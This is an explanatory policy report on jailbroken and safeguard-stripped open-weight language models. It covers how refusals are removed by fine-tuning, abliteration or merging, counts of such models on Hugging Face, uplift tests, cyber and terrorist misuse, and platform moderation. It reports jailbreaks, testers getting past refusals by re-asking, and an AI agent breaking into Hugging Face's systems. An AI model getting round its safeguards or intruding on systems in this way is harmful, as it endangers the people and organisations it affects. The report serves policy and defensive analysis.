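# Restricting access to jailbroken and unguarded language models: the options and their costs

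## What is an unguarded model, and who could restrict it?

An unguarded model is an open-weight language model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or DeepSeek, takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (typically billions of them) that it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and a computer big enough to hold them can run the model or change its weights.

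Developers choose how widely to release a model's weights. The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer controls or authorises, and customers send text and get text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. Most so-called open source AI is only open-weight, because the developer withholds the data and training code. This hardly matters for restricting access, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. A closed model's weights can also be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

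### Safeguards and how they come off

Developers use two kinds of safeguard. The first is refusal training, in which people rate a model's answers and further training adjusts the model's weights towards the answers they rated well, including refusals to help make a bomb. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. The second is a filter, a separate program that checks users' messages and the model's replies, and blocks or records whatever looks dangerous.

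Filters offer little protection once a model's weights are published. A developer can release a filter alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially disable it. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, but its effects are stored in the weights, which the user can edit. Modifiers remove it by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected data), by abliteration (editing the weights to suppress the tendency to refuse), or by merging the model with another that has already lost its safeguards. The creator of one automated tool claimed to have stripped Google's Gemma 4 of its safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Researchers are working on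 safeguards that would survive these modifications, so far with limited success.

An unguarded model may still refuse some unsafe requests, and an ordinary one complies with some, so "no longer refuses" is a slight simplification. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also erode safeguards. A company that adapts a model for its help desk may therefore weaken its refusals without meaning to.

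### Three cases that look alike

A model that gives harmful help may be a jailbroken closed model, an unguarded open-weight model, or one built for harm. The options for restricting access differ greatly among these three types.

| Case | Is the change permanent? | Can others copy it? | Can the developer patch or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken closed model | No; the weights stay as they were | They can copy the jailbreak, but not the model | Yes, though new jailbreaks keep appearing |
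| Unguarded open-weight model | Yes; the weights themselves are different | Yes, the whole model | Not the copies people already hold |
| Model built for harm | It had no safeguards to lose | Only if its maker lets the weights out | The maker could while hosting it, but has little reason to |

A jailbreak is an input, such as a disguised harmful request, that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards. The developer can train the model against it, adjust the filters or close the user's account. These measures don't end jailbreaking. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they describe attackers and developers as continually adapting to each other. The developer can keep responding to attacks on a model it hosts, but jailbreaks also work on open-weight models, and the developer cannot send a fix to every copy of those.

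Fine-tuning services, which some developers of closed models sell, fall between these two cases. Researchers have shown that customers can use them to override safeguards. This changes the model's weights, but the developer controls the machines that hold the altered model and can still delete it.

Models built for harm are probably the rarest of the three. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and criminals have cheaper options. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of unguarded models in cybercrime, found people on underground forums sharing scripts for home-made alternatives to the malicious models that others sell. ThreatDown, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, reported in 2026 that criminals increasingly rent access to mainstream models instead of using custom-built AI. A "malicious model" can also be somebody's open-weight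 model with extra training for crime, in which case everything in the table's second row applies to it too. It differs in its evident purpose. Someone who trains a model for fraud and advertises it that way will find it harder to point to lawful uses than someone who only removes refusals.

It can be impossible to tell from outside which kind of unguarded model is in use. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company said the model behind it could be a jailbroken hosted one or an unrestricted open-weight one, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that several days later OpenAI traced the intrusion to two of its own models, which it had been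 running with lowered safety requirements in an internal test. The models were neither jailbroken nor open-weight, so a ban on unguarded open-weight models would not have stopped the intrusion.

### From developer to user

Alder is an invented model with 70 billion weights. Before it reaches a user's laptop, it may be handled by a developer, a modifier, a repackager, a hosting platform and perhaps an inference provider. Legislatures and courts mostly act on Alder by putting duties or liability on one of these parties, or else they act against the user directly.

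While Alder runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can see what people ask it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer in this position can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. The developer can also release the model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, first let vetted security partners test that model, then widened access through its own service, and finally published the weights. (This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI.) Staging gives people time to find problems while the developer can still act on them, but the developer can't control the weights once they are published.

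Once someone downloads Alder, the developer loses all of those controls over that copy. Alder is a file, a copy works exactly as well as the original, and running it requires no account, permission or internet connection. Deleting the download page removes one source, but existing copies keep working. A safer version replaces the old one only where the holder installs it. Opening a model is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluation found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

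*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of open weights, taken from earlier work: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to adapt and run a model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and the developer's inability to monitor use. These properties also make open weights useful. People who want privacy or independence from a supplier may count even the last two as benefits.

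Next a modifier downloads Alder and removes its refusals. If this happens on the modifier's own machine, nobody else sees it. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to actors with resources like a developer's, and argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any single tier. A professional team can do the difficult work once, and thousands of people with no skill can then download the result. It is therefore more informative to ask whether anyone will publish an altered Alder than to count how many people could make one. Until the modifier publishes the altered version, it exists in one place and the modifier can still delete it.

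The developer might invoke Alder's licence at this point if it forbids the change, but many licences don't. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that over 60% of the licences uploaders report are permissive, meaning they put few conditions on what people do with a model. They also found that models derived from other models tend to have more permissive licences, which sometimes depart from what the original licence allowed.

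Alder is still too big for most people to run. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, its 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes. A repackager stores each weight in 4 bits instead, which shrinks the file to about 35 gigabytes but loses some accuracy, and reposts it in a format that runs on ordinary computers. More than half of the unguarded models Sokhansanj identified were in a format of this kind. The repackager may never have touched a safeguard and doesn't see the eventual users, but could decline to convert a model whose description says it is unguarded. Several versions of Alder are now in circulation, perhaps under different names, and a search for exact copies of the modifier's file will miss the converted ones. Better matching is possible, because according to *modelDNA* (2026), at least ten recent papers demonstrate traces of a parent model that survive fine-tuning, merging or compression.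 But a tool that looks for these traces can also flag the wrong model, which *modelDNA* treats as a worse error than missing a match.

These versions are usually stored on a hosting platform, which can see the uploader's account, the files, the number of downloads, and any description the uploader wrote. The description is often missing or incomplete. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models had no descriptive document. The field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified, and *modelDNA* cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Taking down one descendant of a model does not remove the others, and there can be many. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants across five generations.

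A platform can remove a model, or require users to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading it. Users may be able to avoid these requirements, because a third party can repost Alder without the login that the developer required. Removal is more effective, and Bengio and colleagues judge it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere. But platforms don't always remove such models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while plenty of others remained. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that Hugging Face has also taken down a modified version of GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy. It also describes users urging one another to save private copies of open models,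 which no platform can remove.

Users without a machine that can hold even the smaller Alder can buy access from an inference provider, which runs the model on its own hardware. This gives the provider roughly the control the developer originally had. It has its customers' account details, can see their requests, can add filters and know-your-customer checks, and can cut people off. Customers never receive the weights, so closing an account ends their access, at least until they find another provider. Fewer people can run more capable models at home, so control through providers matters more for those models.

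Providers can choose not to restrict the models they host. SC Media reported in September 2026 that a company was selling access to open-weight models without their safeguards, including GLM-5.3, for security testing and similar work. Customers could set up their own moderation, but the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its website advertises "zero retention by default", so an investigator might later find no record of what a customer had requested. Such services used to be scarce. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one unguarded model among the 529 offered by one large aggregator.

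Other users download Alder and run it themselves. Some have good reasons. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. But neither the developer nor the platform can see which users these are. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models while they run, finds no shared monitoring layer for a model on a customer's own machine and relies on controlling the chips instead. Outsiders can observe some of these models when people leave them reachable from the internet. Researchers who surveyed such servers could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, Carrier Management (2026) reported. A laptop that never goes online would not appear in such a survey. Police can seize it if they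 have another reason to suspect its owner, but this removes just one copy of the model.

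## How many unguarded models are there, and what harm do they add?

Public sites offer thousands of unguarded models, many of them small enough to run on a laptop. Nobody has an exact count, because uploaders don't have to say what they did to a model, and testing every model on Hugging Face, which held over two million by September 2025, would be impractical. Three studies have instead estimated the number there, mostly from uploaders' descriptions of their models.

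### Three counts

The most recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (the pages and files under which uploaders publish models), dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 30.3% of them as false hits. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were originals (models whose safeguards the uploader had removed), 8,164 were repackaged copies of such models, 547 were merged models, and 178 were collections of harmful training data.

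There are about 2.4 repackaged copies for every original, but the copies are unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one modifier's 192 originals, while 61% of modifiers published just one model. Three repackagers made 52% of all the copies, so a platform that wanted to remove copies could reach about half of them through three accounts. One of the three repackagers seems to convert almost any model, since unguarded models make up only 6% of its output.

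Sokhansanj's count in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* is about six months older and uses a broader search. He searched models' names, tags and descriptions for 18 markers, excluded models that don't generate text, and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. His markers included "uncensored" and "jailbreak", but also "roleplay" and "unlock". Someone can train a model to role-play characters without changing its refusals, so some of the 8,608 are probably not unguarded.

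In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 language models and recorded which other models and training data each was derived from. A description that doesn't mention refusals may still name the model's parent, and a model is very likely unguarded if both its parent and its training data are. A program trained on these records labelled 11,598 of the models as lacking safeguards. Lin and colleagues tested a sample of 84 of these with harmful requests and judged all 84 to be correctly labelled.

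| Study | Data up to | How it identified models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Search terms and known accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Search terms, then filtering rules | 8,608 repositories |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Search terms, then a program that traces parent models and training data | 11,598 models |

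The totals are similar in size partly by coincidence. The last one includes models that never had any refusal training. Its most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is an unmodified early Mistral model. About three-quarters of the 11,598 are compressed versions of other models on the list, and 10a Labs also counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. The 3,471 originals are a better starting point for estimating how many times people have removed a model's safeguards and published the result. The larger totals are more useful for estimating how many pages a platform would have to take down.

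### Why the counts are uncertain

A keyword search finds models whose uploaders advertise what they did. It misses altered models with innocent names and picks up models whose descriptions mention safeguards for some other reason. Lin and colleagues tested several ways of telling models with safeguards from those without, using 2,436 models split evenly between the two. Keyword matching classified 74% correctly, a language model that read the descriptions 85%, and their own program nearly 99%. These figures probably overstate accuracy, because the researchers worked out the correct answers from directories, tags and descriptions. Models with no description, which are the hardest to classify, could hardly appear in such a test.

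10a Labs combined a keyword search with a language model, GPT-5, but did not have people check a sample of the results. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates, which indicates how many false hits the search terms produced, not how often GPT-5 was wrong. It may have kept some ordinary models and rejected some unguarded ones. GPT-5 is much stronger than the model Lin and colleagues tested, so it may well have done better than 85%, but nobody has tested it on this task.

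Other gaps lower the count, because none of the three studies systematically searched other hosting platforms, private repositories or files that people pass to each other directly. Lin and colleagues did check whether the models they had found on Hugging Face also appeared on five other platforms, and a third of the models did.

The growth figures are more reliable than the totals, since a consistent method should produce roughly the same errors each month. 10a Labs found that modifiers published about 89 originals a month until a program that automates the work came out in November 2025. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had published at least one original rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Better labelling could account for part of the increase, if the program adds a recognisable tag to what it produces, but it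 is unlikely to account for all of it.

Use is harder to measure than supply. The models in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular ordinary model. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because a program on a rented server may download the same model every time it starts, while somebody who keeps a copy for years counts once.

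### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an unguarded model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. In a similar, earlier search by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals read through the results for seven days and found 229 applications. They judged 14 of them (6%) to be malicious.

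Much of this disagreement is probably because the two studies define malicious applications differently. 10a Labs' malicious class covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include much erotic fiction. 10a Labs classed everything else as "ambiguous" and had no class for harmless applications. Lin and colleagues flagged 14 applications, all for role-play or storytelling and mostly erotic, and considered most of the others benign. The 10a Labs figures for particular types are more informative. They show that 37% of applications were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, 16% processed documents, and nine applications were dedicated malware generators. A cybersecurity tool may serve a criminal or someone paid to test a company's defences, and its code often looks the same in both cases.

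Most of these projects are also obscure. GitHub users can "star" a project they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, before modifiers had the automated program, and coincided with the spread of a service that makes models easy to install. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on how easy models are to run than on how many models exist. If so, the monthly number of new unguarded models is a poor guide to how much people use them.

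### Do the answers help anyone?

Removing a model's refusals makes it more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 such requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The average compliance rate was 80.0% for the modified models and 19.2% for the ordinary ones. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, citing a preprint of the same study.) For direct requests for harmful instructions, such as help with a phishing scam, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Sokhansanj favoured large, recent modified models that could still run on high-end consumer hardware, so the average may not hold for the thousands he left out.

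A model that complies with a request can still give a wrong answer. Sokhansanj counted a partial answer as compliance and did not check whether following it would work. The harm a model adds depends on uplift, the help it gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary public sources, so measuring that harm requires a comparison with those sources.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models in a pilot it published in July 2026. Of these models, 23 were open-weight and four were closed. Two of the open-weight models were unguarded versions made by third parties. The requests covered 26 of the 152 types of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list, and testers worded each request in three ways: with a stated wish to do harm, with no reason given, and as a researcher's question.

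The two unguarded models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and another 15% gave the content after a warning. Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning.

To measure uplift, the testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each request to find what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. They then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of answers gave real help beyond what the searches returned. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave instructions that the graders considered accurate enough to act on.

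This is worrying, but most of the problem comes from models with safeguards. The sample included only two unguarded models, so at least 13 of the 15 models must have had their safeguards in place. If every model received the same number of requests, the two unguarded models produced about 7% of the answers, so models with safeguards must have produced at least three-quarters of the answers that gave uplift.

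The pilot's main limitation is that each test consisted of one question and one answer. The testers didn't follow up, try again after a refusal or use a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism therefore treats its results as lower bounds, which seems right for ordinary models, since many users would persist. But an unguarded model that already complies with every request can't comply with more, so a longer test would probably narrow the difference in compliance between ordinary and unguarded models. Longer exchanges might also produce more useful answers from both.

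The pilot also has no human participants. It shows that a model can write something more useful than a set of search results, but not that a would-be attacker could use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested this for biology in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

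Written tests can overstate how much models help novices in the laboratory. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models now outperform PhD-level experts at open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting experiments. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice, which a good protocol doesn't supply, and a novice following one may still not notice which step went wrong.

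I would not read the trial as showing that models are harmless, though.

A trial of that size can miss a modest benefit, and much better models have come out since mid-2025. The trial also provides little evidence about crimes that require only text, since someone who asks for a phishing email or malicious code can use the answer as written.

### Documented misuse

The evidence of real use is strongest for cybercrime. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers run software that security testers built to probe networks automatically, using either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that none of the weaknesses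 the attackers exploit are new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools make attacks faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent.

The agency reached a similar view in its annual review, published earlier the same month. It expects states and criminals to use AI mainly to scale up existing techniques, not to find new vulnerabilities, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the agency also observed Russian hackers retraining open models for intelligence work instead of building their own.

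In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The US House Homeland Security Committee, which took part in a joint House investigation of Chinese AI models, cites public reports that the attacker used an automated testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The model is open-weight, but the committee's account doesn't establish that anyone had removed its safeguards. The attacker may not have needed to, because some of these models rarely refuse requests.

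Criminals also use closed models. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders had used AI at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. The count includes only accounts with enough detail to study. Nobody can compile an equivalent list for models that run on people's own machines, so a comparison of known cases will overstate closed models' share of the misuse.

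Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned models without safeguards, 20 of which advertised applications. Their method relied on the names of known models, so it would have missed sellers who didn't name their model.

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 terrorist plots or attacks in which AI was used as an operational assistant, and had linked them to more than 70 deaths. These figures cover AI tools in general and don't separate out unguarded models. They also don't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

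Researchers disagree about how much terrorists will want such models. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026), argue that AI does more to make terrorists efficient than to transform what they do, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism's director accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because an unguarded model on a private computer fits that description, and no company can see what its user asks. They differ over whether a capable unguarded model is yet simple and cheap to run, which depends a great deal on its size.

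Some harms don't require a very capable model. Lin and colleagues describe a paid erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users that had drawn reports of prompts involving child sexual abuse. Its operator prohibited such prompts and had begun to remove them, but users found ways around the rules. The service ran on two unguarded models with 7 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer.

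### How far open models trail closed ones

An unguarded model is about as capable as the open-weight model it was made from, though further training can change this somewhat. As long as the best open models trail the best closed ones, unguarded models will too. This gap gives defenders some time to prepare after a new capability appears in a closed model, before anyone can download something similar without safeguards.

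Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones range from about three to eight months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

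Open models seem to lag closed ones by somewhat longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. Lyptus measures a model by how long the hardest tasks it can manage would take a human, and found that this time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, the best closed models can handle attacks that would take a human about twice as long as those the best open models can handle.

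The most detailed cyber test is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier on this test. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results don't show how a model would fare against a well-protected company.

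Open models were also much cheaper. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model, and so may accept the weaker model, particularly against the badly protected targets the NCSC describes.

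A single number for the gap can mislead, because progress is uneven. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, The Decoder reported. On a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Two months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. American developers compete with Zhipu and might gain from restrictions on it, but a US government institute also rated Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

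Closed models have since advanced. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published a new warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, they would reach the level closed models had reached by then between April and July 2027.

By the same arithmetic, open-weight models probably matched the mid-2025 models in the biology trial by early 2026. The trial's result may therefore apply fairly well to the unguarded models of that time, but much less well to those of December 2026. This is a rough guess, since AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

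### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Estimating marginal risk requires a baseline, and the right baseline depends on the restriction.

A legislature considering whether to stop developers publishing models like Alder, the invented 70-billion-weight model, should compare a world with Alder's weights to one without them. Without them, a fraudster might use another open model, buy access to a closed one or manage without AI. If the weights are already public, a rule against removing safeguards can at best prevent the extra harm that the altered Alder makes possible compared with the original. The original refuses some requests, but the fraudster might jailbreak it. If fifty copies of the altered version are in circulation, a platform that deletes one prevents only the harm from people who wouldn't have found another. The marginal risk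 can be large in the first comparison and close to zero in the last.

The added harm also varies with the model. An unguarded model with 8 billion weights, about the most common size in Sokhansanj's data, fills roughly 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and runs on a good laptop. It probably adds little to crimes that take expertise, because a small model is more likely to give a confident wrong answer, and the attackers in the South Korean and British evidence chose more capable models or didn't need new capabilities at all. For sexual material involving children, harassment or crude scam messages, a small model is good enough, and it gives the user privacy that a closed service does not. But thousands of similar models already exist and people have saved copies, so adding or removing one makes very little difference.

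Publishing a near-frontier model could add substantial marginal risk, because it gives help that small models can't, and the main alternative is a closed model whose developer can monitor requests and ban accounts. The model's size limits the number of possible users. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so almost everyone would need a company or a well-equipped criminal group to run it for them. The marginal risk is greatest in the months before another open model catches up, and before defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the model can find.

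It is less clear how much of that risk comes from removing the safeguards. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When the original model already complies, an unguarded version adds hardly any risk, so a ban on altering it would achieve little. Removing safeguards matters more for models that do refuse. Most of the unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test refused the great majority of unsafe requests, so modifying them made a real difference to what an unskilled user could get.

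Developers have an incentive not to train their models to refuse reliably. If they do, people can remove the refusals, and the altered model may then appear in studies of unguarded AI. A model with little refusal training doesn't need to be altered, so a rule that covers only altered models would miss it.

One weakness of marginal risk as a basis for policy is that the baseline moves. Each new open-weight model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and so pass a test that compares it with what is already available. After ten such releases, the total increase in risk could be large. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine, avoids this problem, but it counts harm that older models already make possible as harm added by the new one, even though nobody can recall the older models.

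## Can hosting platforms keep unguarded models off their sites?

A hosting platform can delete any model it stores. It is harder to decide which models to delete, find their copies and stop people from uploading them again. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, which had more than 3 million models and 18 million users in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

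### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, last captured the policy on 21 October 2026 and had recorded no changes since it began tracking it.

The most relevant rule, in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Suppose a modifier removes the refusals from Alder, the invented 70-billion-weight model, and uploads the result with the description "answers everything". The first half of the rule doesn't seem to apply, because the modifier designed the model to answer questions in general. A moderator could read the second half as covering any model that can write malware on request, but that would include many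 ordinary programming models, which Hugging Face can hardly mean to ban. If the moderator instead reads it as covering only models made or advertised for writing malware, the altered Alder is allowed.

Another rule is stricter but covers only two kinds of harm. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This rule depends on what a model could do, whatever its purpose, and deliberately removing refusals increases that risk. The rule is probably the policy's best basis for removing a general-purpose unguarded model. However, ConductAtlas' index describes it as a rule for Australian users, so it may not bind most uploaders.

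Hugging Face also reserves a general right to moderate other content as machine learning advances, under a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. It could therefore remove every unguarded model without changing its policy. But these rules don't clearly commit it to removing a model that has no evident harmful purpose.

### Content or tool?

Purpose matters so much in these rules because moderators can't judge a model by looking at it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes this as one of the trickiest problems platforms have faced. An AI system can contain content and is also an open-ended tool.

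A model trained on one actress's photographs to produce more pictures of her is close to being content. Her likeness is in the weights, so a moderator can judge the file much as they would a photograph. A general-purpose language model is closer to a tool, because it can use the same knowledge of chemistry to explain a school experiment or a bomb, depending on what somebody types. A moderator who opens Alder's file finds 70 billion numbers and has to judge what strangers might do with the model.

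Testing can help platforms identify some unguarded models. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised missing safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Sending each model 50 unsafe requests, as Sokhansanj did with a smaller sample, would produce about 325,000 answers, a manageable number for a company of that size.

The results would be harder to act on, because unmodified models also comply with some unsafe requests, and a few, such as GLM-5.2, hardly refuse at all in some fields. If a platform banned models for what they answer, it would have to ban some developers' own releases. It could ban only altered models, but unaltered ones that behave just as badly would stay up.

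Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes models as needing more in-depth analysis than static content. The company chose consent as its core value. Consent works well as a test for a model of a real person, who either agreed to it or didn't. It is much less useful for a model that will help with a phishing scam, because the victims aren't yet known.

### From a warning tag to a ban

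Hugging Face describes its enforcement measures in its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* and in the section of its policy reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. The mildest is a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which shows visitors to a model a pop-up that they can click through or turn off in their settings. The tag protects people who don't want to come across violent or sexual material, but it doesn't stop anyone looking for an unguarded model.

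Hugging Face can also make a model less visible in its trending list and feeds, which can matter a great deal for models that people find by browsing. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model that installed data-stealing software reached the top of the trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Whoever uploaded it may have inflated the download figure. Lower visibility has less effect on people who search for "uncensored" or follow a link from a forum.

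The next step is to ask the uploader to turn on gating. A developer that gates its own model has some reason to care who downloads it, but a modifier who wants unguarded models to spread does not, and may approve everyone. Users had to accept conditions before they could reach the files of one unguarded version of GLM-5.3 that was still on the site in November 2026. Such gating may produce a list of names, but the uploader decides what to do with them.

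Hugging Face can ask the uploader to make the model private, which ends public downloads but lets the uploader keep the files. If the uploader won't, the platform can disable access. Neither step affects copies on other accounts.

The most severe measure is to suspend or close the account, which takes down everything on it. The third-largest repackager in 10a Labs' count had 364 unguarded copies among more than 26,000 models, so closing that account would remove about 70 ordinary models for every unguarded one. (10a Labs also gives the unguarded share of this account's output as 6%, which doesn't fit those counts. At 6% the ratio would be about 16 to one.)

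Under the policy, moderators act after reviewing a report. Users can flag a model, which opens a discussion on the model's page where the uploader can reply. This works best when a model upsets the people who find it. But most people who find an unguarded model were probably looking for one, so they have little reason to report it.

### The rules on other platforms

GitHub also judges projects by their purpose. It bans those that are designed for, or in any way suggest, using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Its moderators consider context, including how the author configured and marketed the project. GitHub expressly allows dual-use hacking material, which serves both attackers and defenders, but may restrict it in rare cases of very widespread abuse. These rules would probably allow a general-purpose unguarded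 model unless its author promoted it for one of the three banned uses.

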